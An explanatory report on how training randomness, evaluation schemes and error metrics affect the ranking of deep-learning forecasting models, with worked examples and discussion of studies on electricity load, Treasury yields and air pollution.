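# Run-to-run variance in deep-learning forecasting models: how it affects model rankings and how to report it

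## How a forecasting model gets its error score

Time-series forecasting means predicting a quantity's future values from its past ones, such as tomorrow's hourly electricity demand from the past week's. Statisticians long did this with fairly compact formulas. Many researchers now use deep learning, in which a computer adjusts the internal numbers (the weights) of a neural network with several layers until the network's output fits past data. To find out which network forecasts best, researchers have each one predict a period left out of that data, combine its errors into a score, and rank the networks by score.

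Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and involves other random choices, so training the same network twice on the same data tends to give different forecasts and different error scores. A ranking based on one score per model can therefore change when someone retrains the models. How much this matters depends on what the score measures and how it is produced.

### One score from start to finish

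In *A Comparative Assessment of Deep Learning Models for Day-Ahead Load Forecasting*, Pelekis, Seisopoulos and colleagues (2023) compared how well five kinds of network forecast Portugal's national electricity load, hour by hour, one day ahead. They used data from 2013 to 2019 for training, 2020 for validation and 2021 for testing.

The computer adjusts the model's weights using the training period. Researchers use the validation period to choose settings that training doesn't adjust, such as the number of layers or how many past hours the network sees. They use the test period only for the final score. *Beyond Numerical Time Series* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, follows the same rule. If researchers chose settings using the test period, they would pick those that happened to suit that period, and the score would make the model look more accurate than it is.

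In the Portuguese study, each training example paired a stretch of past load with the 24 hours that followed. Each example started one hour after the previous one, so a network that took 192 hours of past load as input had 61,129 examples. Training reduced the average squared error over these examples. For each kind of network, the team tried 100 combinations of settings and kept the one with the lowest percentage error on 2020. They then retrained from scratch with those settings on data from 2013 to 2020 and used the retrained network to forecast each of the 365 days of 2021 separately. The score was the average error over the 8,760 forecast hours, measured against the recorded load.

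The split has to be by date. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) avoids a random split because it could let a model learn from days after the ones it has to forecast. Forecasters call this data leakage, and it has less obvious forms. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that smoothing or rescaling a whole series before splitting it also carries information from the test period into training. Pelekis and colleagues avoided this by rescaling with only the range of the training years.

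### Fixed and rolling origins

The forecast origin is the last known data point before a forecast begins, and the horizon is the length of time the forecast covers. A fixed-origin evaluation uses one origin, and the model forecasts everything after it at once. This is quick and makes leakage easy to prevent, but a single series yields only one forecast for each step ahead. If the horizon includes Christmas, the score largely reflects how well the model forecasts Christmas. Svetunkov (2025) warns in *Rolling Origin* that an outlier or a sudden shift in level can even put a poor model ahead of a better one.

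A rolling-origin evaluation repeatedly moves the forecast origin forward and makes a new forecast. Svetunkov's example has 25 observations, a horizon of three steps and eight origins. The first origin is observation 15, so the first forecast covers observations 16 to 18. The model then receives observation 16 and forecasts 17 to 19, continuing this way until the eighth forecast covers 23 to 25. Each forecast period is a test window, and the model's score is its average error over all the windows.

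If the model retrains as the origin moves, its training data can come from an expanding or a sliding window. An expanding window keeps everything from the beginning of the series, so it grows with each move. A sliding window keeps a constant length and drops the oldest observations as new ones arrive. Some authors call it a rolling window, which is easy to confuse with the rolling origin. According to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, most practitioners prefer the expanding window, especially for short series, where each observation matters more. The sliding window makes more sense when the distant past no longer resembles the present.

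Singh, Ogunfunmi and Das (2026), in *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics*, tried both sliding and expanding training windows on 47 years of daily US Treasury yields. The sliding window held 1,044 business days, about four years. They trained each model on it, forecast the next 15 business days, then moved the window forward five days and repeated the process to the end of the data. The expanding window began with the same 1,044 days and grew by five days at each step.

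Retraining a neural network at every step takes a lot of computation, and Hewamalage and colleagues note that machine-learning practitioners more often retrain only occasionally, feeding the newest observations to the existing model in between. The Portuguese study used 365 origins and fed new observations to the same model throughout the test year without retraining. The household electricity benchmark uses 48 origins, spaced seven days apart, in a 359-day test period, and reserves the preceding 180 days for tuning. Each forecast covers 30 days, so neighbouring test windows overlap heavily and most test days are forecast several times.

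These choices can change which model scores best. In *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, Monahan and da Silva (2026) used three models to forecast daily levels of PM10, a class of airborne particles, at 425 European stations and 365 American ones. Switching from a single split by date to a rolling origin changed the best model at 35.3% of the European stations and 31.5% of the American ones. Smaller changes within one scheme, such as moving the retraining dates, changed the best model at no more than 4.9% of the European stations. Scores from different schemes are therefore a poor basis for comparing models, even without randomness in training.

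### RMSE and MAPE

Two scores appear throughout the forecasting literature. Write $y_t$ for the true value at time $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ for the forecast and $m$ for the number of forecast values. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}(y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2}$$

and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\frac{|\hat{y}_t-y_t|}{|y_t|}$$

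RMSE comes in the units of the data, and squaring gives large errors extra weight. MAPE is a percentage, which makes it easy to explain to people who do not know the data. Here are two invented models, A and B, forecasting the same four values:

| True value | Forecast of A | Error of A | Forecast of B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 1 (5%) | 26 | 6 (30%) |
| 50 | 49 | 1 (2%) | 44 | 6 (12%) |
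| 100 | 105 | 5 (5%) | 106 | 6 (6%) |
| 200 | 187 | 13 (6.5%) | 194 | 6 (3%) |

A's squared errors are 1, 1, 25 and 169. They average 49, so its RMSE is 7. B's squared errors are all 36, so its RMSE is 6, and B is better by RMSE. The percentage errors average 4.6% for A and 12.8% for B, so A is much better by MAPE. The rankings differ because A's one large miss is on the largest value, 200. RMSE squares the miss, which gives it more weight, while MAPE divides it by 200, which gives it less. A power grid operator would probably want B, because missing a peak is the mistake that does the most harm.

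Dividing by the true value causes worse problems when that value is near zero. If the first true value were 0.5 instead of 20 and all the errors stayed the same size, neither RMSE would change, but A's error of 1 would be 200% of the true value and B's error of 6 would be 1,200%. The MAPEs would rise to about 53% for A and 305% for B, almost entirely because of that one hour. A forecast of zero at all four points would score exactly 100%, which is better than B. If a true value is exactly zero, MAPE is infinite or undefined. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) shows that series with zeros are quite ordinary, with examples that include monthly sales of a lubricant and the stock returns of the Walt Disney Corporation.

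Hewamalage and colleagues explain that the mean of the possible outcomes minimises squared error, while the median minimises absolute error, and that the two differ for a lopsided quantity. MAPE tends to favour low forecasts when neither the quantity nor the forecast can go below zero, because the error of a forecast that is too low is at most 100%, while the error of one that is too high has no limit.

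Singh and colleagues compute an RMSE for each test window and then average those values. Pooling the squared errors from all windows before taking the root can give a different result. For example, two equally long windows with RMSEs of 3 and 9 have an average RMSE of 6 but a pooled RMSE of about 6.7. Two papers can therefore report different RMSEs for the same forecasts.

### The naive forecast as a baseline

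A MAPE of 2% may be excellent for one series and embarrassing for another. To give the number a scale, forecasters compare it with the score of a naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value over the whole horizon:

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = y_t$$

Here $h$ is the number of steps ahead. No forecast is better than the naive forecast for a random walk, a series in which each value equals the previous value plus unpredictable noise. Financial series are often close to random walks. On Treasury yields, Singh and colleagues found that the naive forecast and ARIMA, a classical statistical model, beat all the other models overall, including neural networks, except in one block of years.

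When a series has a strong daily or weekly pattern, repeating the last full season is a fairer baseline. Across nine industrial data sources in *IND-Eval* (2026), the plain naive forecast had a scaled error about 22% higher than the seasonal one. For Portuguese load, repeating the previous day gave a MAPE of 6.52%, and repeating the same day of the previous week gave 4.29%. The five kinds of network averaged between 2.43% and 3.36%, so all of them beat both baselines.

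The naive forecast involves no training and no random numbers, so repeating it on the same data gives the same score. *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026) divides each method's RMSE by that of the naive forecast and averages over five runs. It reports standard deviations only for the neural networks, because the deterministic methods' scores don't vary between runs.

### Runs, seeds and the distribution of scores

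In this report, a configuration is a model together with its settings, such as layer size, learning rate, input treatment and training-window scheme. One configuration in the Portuguese study was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic kind of neural network, with two layers of 256 units and the past 192 hours as input. A run is one complete training of a model followed by its evaluation, which gives one value for each error score. If the model is retrained at each origin, a run includes all the origins, because the scores can only be calculated after the last one. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator and so fixes the random choices made in a run.

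Suppose that five runs of one configuration, with five different seeds, give RMSEs of 221, 204, 211, 217 and 207. With $x_i$ for the score of run $i$ and $n$ for the number of runs, three quantities describe them:

$$\bar{x}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i \qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2} \qquad \text{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The mean $\bar{x}$ is 1,060 / 5 = 212. The five runs deviate from it by 9, −8, −1, 5 and −5, and the squared deviations add up to 196. Dividing by $n-1 = 4$ gives 49, so the sample standard deviation $s$ is 7. Dividing by 5 would make the spread look too small, because the deviations are measured from the mean of these same five runs, which is at least as close to them as the unknown long-run mean is. The standard error of the mean, SE, is 7 / √5, or about 3.1.

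The standard deviation describes the spread of single runs. Another run will typically land about 7 from the long-run mean, however many runs are done. The standard error describes the uncertainty in the average, which shrinks with more runs. Twenty independent runs with the same spread would halve it to about 1.6. Both figures describe repeated runs on the same data and test windows. Papers also report standard deviations across test windows, but these mostly reflect differences in how hard each period was to forecast.

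Pelekis and colleagues ran each chosen configuration 30 times, changing only the random initial weights. The MLP had a mean MAPE of 2.44% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. N-BEATS, a deeper network built for forecasting, had a mean of 2.43% with a standard deviation of 0.13. The MLP had the lower mean RMSE, 211.62 compared with 213.7 for N-BEATS. The team thinks this is because the MLP copes better with hours of peak load, which weigh more in RMSE. That may well be right, but the gap of 0.01 points between the mean MAPEs is smaller than the standard error of either one, about 0.02 or 0.03 points, so the averages alone hardly establish an order.

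When the configuration, data and test windows are fixed and the seed is chosen at random, a training procedure's score is a random quantity with a mean, a spread and tails. In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Lehmann and Paromau (2025) argue for treating every performance score this way, with each run as one draw from the distribution. They ran a neural network and a set of boosted decision trees about 1,000 times each on one prediction problem and plotted the RMSEs, which form two broad humps. From only 25 runs, they could estimate with 90% confidence that the RMSE a model exceeds in one run out of ten is between 10.8 and 11.2 for the network and between 9.8 and 10.2 for the trees. Their seeds changed the split between training and test data, so the spread includes the effect of the split, which is constant in a forecasting study with fixed dates.

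A published score is either one draw from such a distribution or a summary of several draws. For the five invented runs, a researcher who trained once might report 221, one who averaged all five would report 212, and one who kept only the best result would report 204. All three could correctly label their number "RMSE". An ensemble combines the forecasts of several runs into a new forecast, which has its own score. Taking the median of the 30 N-BEATS forecasts at each hour gave a MAPE of 1.90%, compared with an average of 2.43% for the individual networks. Another 30 newly trained networks would give a slightly different ensemble score.

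## What makes repeated training runs differ

The five invented runs with RMSEs between 204 and 221 shared the same configuration, dataset and test windows, so the differences must come from training. *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) sorts the causes into two groups. Algorithmic randomness comes from steps that are random by design, such as drawing the initial weights, and setting a seed controls it. Implementation randomness comes from the hardware and software that do the arithmetic, which can cause rounding differences between runs even with the same seed.

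### Random steps in the training algorithm

Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on the training data. Many sets of weights fit the data about equally well, and the initial weights affect which set training reaches, so the resulting networks give similar but not identical forecasts. A fixed seed produces the same initial weights each time.

Echo state networks isolate the effect of random initial weights, because they keep most of those weights fixed and train only the output layer. In *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), average accuracy over many series stayed fairly stable when only the seed changed, but some seeds could produce large errors on a single series.

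The order of the training examples is also random. The computer shuffles the examples, splits them into small batches and adjusts the weights after each batch. Most programs reshuffle before every epoch, which is one pass through all the examples. Each adjustment starts from the weights that the previous one left, so a different order leads to different final weights. This shuffling is harmless in forecasting because it only reorders examples within the training period. The network in the Portuguese load study, for example, could process its 61,129 examples in any order without using any data from the test year.

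Dropout sets a new random selection of the network's internal outputs to zero at each training step, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. Programs normally switch it off for forecasting, so it affects the forecast only through the trained weights. A seed fixes both the dropout pattern and the batch order, but "the seed" may be several seeds. *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the manual of the deep-learning library PyTorch, explains how to set separate seeds for PyTorch, Python, the numerical library NumPy and each process that loads data.

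Early stopping ends training when the error on the validation data no longer improves. Raste, Singh and colleagues (2022) note in *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* that, for tabular data, the program often draws the validation examples at random. A forecasting study usually fixes the validation dates, so the stopping rule involves no chance. But the validation error fluctuates differently in each run, so a small difference between two runs may lead one to stop after 9 epochs and the other after 14. If the seed makes everything else in two runs identical, they stop at the same epoch.

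### Rounding on parallel hardware

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Starting from the left, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. Starting from the right, 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

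Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most deep-learning training, split a long sum among thousands of parallel threads. Some programs add up the partial results in whatever order the threads finish. That order can change between runs, which can alter the rounded total. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) computed one sum ten times in parallel on an ordinary processor. The results differed from about the sixteenth digit onwards, but all ten were identical when the order was fixed.

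Differences in the order of addition don't come from a random number generator, so setting a seed can't remove them. The software must instead use operations that always add in the same order. PyTorch's manual lists several operations that don't do so by default, including part of the training calculation for attention, the mechanism by which transformer networks weigh different parts of their input. In some software versions, the problem also affects long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a series one step at a time and are common in forecasting.

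The fixed-order operations are often slower. Zhuang and colleagues timed ten image-recognition networks on three types of GPU and found that deterministic training took between 1.01 and 2.11 times as long. In a separate test of a small network with large filters, it took about 7.5 times as long on the oldest GPU.

### How a tiny difference reaches the score

Training can make an error in the sixteenth digit grow large enough to matter. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a network to sort small images into ten classes, then trained it again with everything identical except one initial weight, which they changed by the smallest amount the computer can store. The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three. The networks still differed at the end of training,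 although their accuracies were close again, at 90.0% and 90.12%.

Summers and Dinneen also ran the network 100 times for each source of randomness, varying that source and fixing the rest. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 points for the initial weights, 0.25 for the order of the data, 0.23 for random changes to the images and 0.22 for GPU arithmetic alone. Varying everything together gave 0.26. Earlier, Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, found that the standard deviation of the test loss (the error measure used in training) from GPU effects alone was more than 80% of that from all sources together. So fixing the seed may remove very little of the variation if the GPU arithmetic can still differ between runs.

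Findings differ on when training is most sensitive to small changes. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) changed a copy of a partly trained network once, then trained both versions with identical batches and arithmetic. Changing a single weight made the two versions diverge if it was done near the start of training, but not if it was done later. Summers and Dinneen, however, found nearly the full spread between runs even when they kept training identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs. The results probably differ because Kwok and colleagues disturbed the network only once, whereas Summers and Dinneen let training vary randomly from epoch 50 to the end.

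All of these experiments used networks for images or text. Forecasting networks learn by the same kind of repeated adjustment, so the same mechanism should apply to them, but the effects may be larger or smaller.

### What a fixed seed guarantees

A run with a fixed seed and deterministic operations should give the same result each time on the same machine with the same software. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a training run that outsiders can check step by step, calls this determinism and reserves "reproducibility" for identical results on different hardware. Two models of GPU can produce different results, even when each repeats its own exactly, because they split sums differently.

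The same seed can produce different random numbers on different hardware. In the experiments in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), five types of GPU generated lists of random integers from the same seed. The lists were identical up to a length of 40,960, but at 40,961 the oldest GPU's list differed from the others. PyTorch doesn't guarantee identical results across releases or between a GPU and a CPU, even with the same seed.

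Nagumo, Woods and Rico-Ramirez (2026), in *The Unreliable Narrator*, hadn't kept the original software environment for their LSTMs, which predict river flow, and couldn't reproduce their earlier results after rebuilding it. They then compared environments with different versions of PyTorch, the GPU software CUDA and other libraries. They scored the predictions by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average flow. On one river with flow records, the score was 0.88 ± 0.01 across environments. When they treated the same river as if it had no records, the score fell to 0.31 ± 0.15. The predictions were identical when the environment, seed and training data were all fixed.

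The software version therefore made little difference where the model had relevant data but a large one where it had to extrapolate. This evidence comes from only one river, but a much larger experiment on images found a similar pattern. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 networks on photographs and estimated how much their true accuracy varied, excluding variation due to the choice of test images. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on photographs similar to the training data and 0.257 on sketches. A forecasting test period comes after the training data and may differ from it, so results could well vary more between runs in the test period than in validation.

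A repeatable result is also not necessarily typical, because a fixed seed gives only one draw from the distribution of results. If seed 42 gives an RMSE of 221 in the invented example, it will give 221 every time, and ten repetitions will have a standard deviation of zero even though the average over seeds is about 212. Using the same seed for two models doesn't make their comparison fair either, because networks of different sizes use the random numbers for different weights.

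A seed with a good score may not be worth keeping. Jordan trained 60,000 copies of an image classifier and split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their advantage was mostly luck with particular images.

### Choosing the settings and the data

So far the configuration and the data have stayed the same. But a study usually starts with a search for good settings (hyperparameters), often among random combinations. The Portuguese team tried 100 for each kind of network. Another search could try a different 100 and choose another configuration. Even with the same 100, the best-scoring one could change, because each validation score comes from a run that is itself random. Fixing the search's seed, along with everything that affects the runs inside it, makes the chosen configuration repeatable.

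Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) compared these sources in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, and later work often starts from their results. They used five tasks: two on images, two on text and one on predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. For each source of randomness in training, they did 200 runs that varied only that source. They also repeated the hyperparameter search 20 times with each of three search methods, using up to 200 trials per search. To measure the effect of the data, they used bootstrapping, which meant drawing training examples at random with replacement and testing on the examples left over.

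Resampling the data caused the most variance. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much. The order of the training examples caused about as much as the initial weights, as did the hyperparameter search on average. The usual practice of repeating runs with new initial weights therefore missed most of the uncertainty about how well a method would do on new data.

Bouthillier and colleagues then asked how best to estimate a method's average performance with limited computing time. The ideal is to repeat everything, including the search, for every run. For 100 runs that took 1,070 hours. Searching once and reusing the settings took 21 hours, about 51 times less. But runs that share a choice also share its luck, which makes their scores correlated. With $V$ for the variance of a single score, $\rho$ for the average correlation between two scores and $n$ for the number of runs,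 the variance of the mean is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{x})=\frac{V}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n}\,\rho V$$

More runs shrink the first term but not the second. If $V = 49$ (a standard deviation of 7) and the correlation between runs is 0.2, five runs give a variance of 9.8 + 7.84 = 17.64. The standard error is then 4.2, compared with 3.1 for five independent runs. Even with 100 correlated runs, the standard error is 3.2, still slightly higher than with five independent runs.

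Randomising more sources of variation lowers the correlation between runs. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the initial weights, even 100 runs were equivalent to no more than about two ideal ones. When they varied everything except the hyperparameter search, 100 runs were equivalent to between two and 100 ideal ones, depending on the task, for the same computing time. The extra randomness improves the estimate because the aim is to measure performance over all these choices, and a choice held fixed shifts every run in the same way. If the aim is only to measure how one configuration performs on one test period, the effects of those particular settings and dates don't count as error.

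### What carries over to time series

Initial weights, batch order, dropout and GPU arithmetic work the same way in forecasting, and varying them all together takes no extra compute. The result on data is harder to transfer because Bouthillier and colleagues assume the examples are independent draws from one distribution, so any example can go into the training set or the test set. Consecutive hours of electricity load are not independent, and splitting them at random would cause data leakage.

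Raste and colleagues split two years of hourly bicycle rental data at random in 50 ways, and a neural network's mean squared error ranged over 0.026. When they fixed the split and used 50 different training seeds, the error ranged over only 0.010. This is consistent with Bouthillier and colleagues' finding that the choice of data changes results more than randomness in training does. But a forecaster can't use random splits like these, so the larger figure doesn't measure the uncertainty of a forecast for next month.

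Forecasters can instead move the forecast origin, start the training data at different dates or add more series, but these are weaker substitutes. Neighbouring windows overlap or share the same weather and holidays, so 50 of them carry less information than 50 independent samples. Changing the dates can also change what is being tested, because a model trained on data up to 2019 and one trained on data up to 2021 have learned from different conditions. Using the same dates for every model makes a comparison fairer, but it doesn't show whether the same model would be best in another year. This limitation seems to matter, because in the air-pollution study by Monahan and da Silva, a different evaluation scheme changed the best model at about a third of stations.

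With the data fixed, the effect of the seed varies a lot between forecasting problems. *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* (2025) ran one transformer configuration with five seeds on several standard datasets. On hourly temperatures of an electricity transformer, the standard deviation of the mean squared error was 1.0% of the mean for forecasts 96 steps ahead and 2.8% for 720 steps ahead. On weather data, the standard deviation itself was at most 0.001 at every horizon. *Learning Probabilistic Filters with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) is a good example of how to isolate the effect of the training seed. It tested filters that estimate the state of a changing system from noisy observations, and varied only the training seed while keeping the test trajectories and test seed fixed. On one of the two systems, the standard deviation over four training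 seeds was between 4% and 6% of the mean error.

### Why the sources do not add up

It is tempting to measure each source separately and add the variances. Suppose that a score $x$ depends on two independent random choices, the initial weights $A$ and the batch order $B$. Its variance splits into three parts:

$$\text{Var}(x)=V_A+V_B+V_{AB}$$

$V_A$ is the variance due to the initial weights after averaging over all batch orders, and $V_B$ is the same for the batch order after averaging over all initial weights. $V_{AB}$ is the interaction, the part that depends on the particular combination. With more sources there is one term for each source, one for each pair, and further terms for larger groups:

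$$\text{Var}(x)=\sum_i V_i+\sum_{i<j}V_{ij}+\dots$$

An extreme invented case shows what an interaction does. Suppose that there are only two possible sets of initial weights and two possible batch orders, with these RMSEs:

| | Batch order 1 | Batch order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Initial weights 1** | 205 | 219 |
| **Initial weights 2** | 219 | 205 |

Every row and every column averages 212, so the two sets of weights do equally well on average, as do the two batch orders, and $V_A$ and $V_B$ are both zero. Each score is 7 away from the average, so the total variance is 49, all of it interaction. If we fix the batch order and vary only the weights, the scores are 205 and 219, and their variance is also 49. Fixing the weights and varying only the order gives 49 again. Adding the two results gives 98, twice the true total, because both experiments measured the same interaction.

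Real training can come close to this. If the effects of the four sources in Summers and Dinneen's experiment had added up, the total standard deviation would have been about 0.47 points instead of 0.26. Training is so unstable that any small change can lead to a different final network, and a second change leads to another that is, on average, no further from the original. Removing one source therefore leaves most of the spread. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring deep learning performance*, give this as a reason to vary only the seed in their 100 runs per model.

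How much each source of randomness adds can depend on the length of training. Jordan trained image classifiers for 64 epochs and got a standard deviation of 0.158 points from varying only the initial weights, compared with 0.160 from varying everything. After only four epochs, the figures were 0.38 and 0.45, so the other sources still added some variation. Forecasting networks that stop early may be closer to the four-epoch case, but Jordan didn't test any forecasting networks.

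Removing some sources of randomness can increase the spread between runs. When Raste and colleagues removed dropout and shuffling and kept only the initial weights random, the range of errors on the bicycle data rose from 0.010 to 0.025. They tuned the settings separately for each version, which may explain part of the rise. The initial weights may also matter more without shuffling and dropout, which can help a network recover from a poor start.

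### Pretrained forecasting models

Some forecasting models now come already trained on a large collection of series, with published weights. In zero-shot forecasting, users enter the past values of their own series and get a forecast without any training. Every user has the same weights, so there is no variation from training on the user's side. For any model that researchers receive already trained, Bouthillier and colleagues' framework leaves only the choice of test data as a source of variation.

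Training is random, so the developers of a released model would have got a slightly different model from another run. *TinyCast* (2026) reports results from three training seeds, across which the model's two benchmark error scores varied by 0.0009 and 0.0022. Users can't see this variation because they receive only one of the possible models.

Evaluations of the same pretrained weights can still produce different scores. The TinyCast developers repeated part of their evaluation on a CPU with 32-bit numbers instead of a GPU with 16-bit numbers, and the scores changed by about 0.001 in the two cases they checked. Some pretrained models forecast by drawing random samples, so their output depends on the seed unless the user draws enough samples to make the effect negligible. A company that offers a model online may also replace it with a new version between evaluations.

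Any training the user does reintroduces variance between runs. *ECHO* (2026) adds a small trained component to pretrained forecasting models without changing their weights. It trains the component with three seeds and tests it with five models on six datasets. Across seeds, the standard deviation of the mean squared error was below 1.4% of the mean in 29 of the 30 combinations, and the component reduced the error with every seed. Fine-tuning, which trains the pretrained weights further, also tends to be much more stable than training from scratch. Kwok and colleagues found it orders of magnitude more stable in their image and language networks, although longer pretraining made fine-tuning less stable in some language models.

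## Which standard deviation a table reports

Many forecasting papers print a standard deviation next to each error score, for example "RMSE 0.15 ± 0.02". This figure can measure the spread across runs, test windows, configurations or series, since a study can produce a score for every combination of these. Readers may assume it is the spread between runs, because training is random.

### Four spreads with the same name

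Suppose that a researcher trains one configuration three times and scores each run on the same four test windows, with these invented RMSEs:

| | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1** | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| **Run 2** | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 | 7 |
| **Run 3** | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| **Average** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 6 |

The run averages of 6, 7 and 5 have a standard deviation of 1. The window averages have a standard deviation of 4, because window 4 was hard for all three networks. Pooling all 12 scores gives about 3.8. The researcher could print any of these correctly calculated standard deviations after the average RMSE of 6. Someone who wants to know how much the score might change after retraining needs the standard deviation of the run averages. The standard deviation of the window averages shows how much the error varies between periods,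 and the pooled one mixes the two effects.

A study with several configurations or several series offers two more choices:

| Standard deviation over | What differs between the scores | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | The seed, and any arithmetic that varies between runs | How much would the score change if someone trained the model again? |
| Test windows | The period to forecast | How uneven is the error over time? |
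| Configurations | The settings | How much depends on choosing good settings? |
| Series or datasets | The quantity to forecast | How much does the error vary from one series to another? |

RMSEs in different units have no meaningful average or spread, so the last row needs either series in the same unit or a score without units, such as MAPE.

When a caption mentions "seeds", the reported spread may come from redrawing the evaluation data or from retraining the model. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) uses five "evaluation data seeds", which redraw the sampled test windows and the simulated sensor faults. The authors state that this check doesn't estimate how much retraining would change the results. *Decomposing Rank Reversals under Temporal Nonstationarity* (2026) fixes the model, the input length and the window, and trains with six seeds, so its confidence intervals,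 labeled "seed-only", describe run-to-run spread.

### Window and seed spreads for the same models

Few papers give both figures, but Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hopformer*, tabulate them separately. They compared their own model, HopFormer, with ten other neural networks on six datasets, using three seeds. With $\ell_{s,w}$ for the error of seed $s$ in window $w$, they calculated

$$\text{SD}_{\text{window}}=\text{sd}_w\big(\text{mean}_s\,\ell_{s,w}\big)\qquad \text{SD}_{\text{seed}}=\text{sd}_s\big(\text{mean}_w\,\ell_{s,w}\big)$$

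These are the same two calculations that gave 4 and 1 above. The error here is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the average absolute error by the average difference between values one season apart in the training data. A season is 24 hours for hourly data and seven days for daily data. Some of the results were:

| Model and dataset | Mean MASE | SD over windows | SD over seeds |
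|---|---|---|---|
| HopFormer, electricity prices | 0.524 | 0.411 | 0.001 |
| PatchTST, electricity prices | 0.624 | 0.451 | 0.011 |
| DLinear, Rossmann store sales | 0.718 | 0.175 | 0.002 |
| NBEATSx, Rossmann store sales | 1.137 | 0.344 | 0.708 |
| TiDE, synthetic electricity | 3.025 | 1.272 | 3.261 |

For PatchTST, a transformer that reads a series in short segments, the window spread is about 40 times the seed spread. The window spread is usually larger, but for TiDE on the synthetic data, the seed spread exceeds even the mean error. One bad run in three could produce that, since two runs with errors of about 1.1 and one of about 6.8 would give the same mean and standard deviation. Three seeds are too few to tell whether such failures are common, but the table does show that neither spread can substitute for the other.

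A deterministic model has a standard deviation over windows but not over seeds. On the electricity prices, the seasonal naive forecast had a standard deviation of 0.581 over windows, more than any of the neural networks in the table. Zhang and colleagues write "n/a" for its standard deviation over seeds because a single run has none, and a zero would suggest that they had repeated it.

### The Treasury yield study

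In the study of US Treasury yields by Singh and colleagues, the lowest mean and the lowest standard deviation sometimes belong to different configurations. Whether this shows a trade-off between accuracy and stable training depends on which standard deviation they calculated.

The data cover US government debt with maturities of 1, 2, 5, 7, 10 and 30 years. The reported dates imply about 2,236 test windows, given 15-day forecasts that start five business days apart.

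They tested nine deep-learning models. Eight had four configurations each, because the training window could slide or expand, and the input could be the raw yields or their daily changes. Using changes, known as differencing, makes a series closer to stationary, meaning that its average and variability don't drift over time. The ninth, TimeGPT, came already trained and had only one configuration. To allow for shifts in the economy, they divided the data into nine time blocks, chose settings such as layer size on the first training window of each block, and kept them until the next block. They also repeated the experiment for forecasts of 20 and 60 business days, with similar results.

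Their main tables give the mean RMSE and MAPE of every configuration, and an appendix gives the standard deviations. Singh and colleagues observe that, within each model, the configuration with the best mean usually has the best standard deviation too, but not in every case. For the one-year yield, a count over the eight models and two scores finds agreement in 11 of 16 cases. Two of the exceptions are:

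| Configuration | Score | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, sliding window, differenced input | MAPE | **5.692** | 9.371 |
| RNN, expanding window, differenced input | MAPE | 5.713 | **8.927** |
| PatchTST, expanding window, raw input | RMSE | **0.1525** | 0.2067 |
| PatchTST, sliding window, raw input | RMSE | 0.1540 | **0.2060** |

The RNN (recurrent neural network) is a simple network that reads a series one step at a time. Its two mean RMSEs differ by 0.4% and the standard deviations by 5%. For PatchTST, the means differ by 1% and the standard deviations by 0.3%. The RMSEs are in percentage points of yield, so the PatchTST means are less than two thousandths of a percentage point apart.

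Some rows of the main table for deep learning probably contain copying errors. Three configurations have almost the same RMSEs: the Informer (another transformer) with an expanding window and differenced input, PatchTST with a sliding window and differenced input, and the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) with an expanding window and raw input. At five of the six maturities, the three values differ by at most 0.000001. At two years, the Informer and TFT values still match, but PatchTST has the same value as at five years. PatchTST and TFT also have nearly identical MAPEs throughout. Three different networks are very unlikely to match this closely by chance, and their standard deviations on the one-year yield differ, at 0.215, 0.237 and 0.194.

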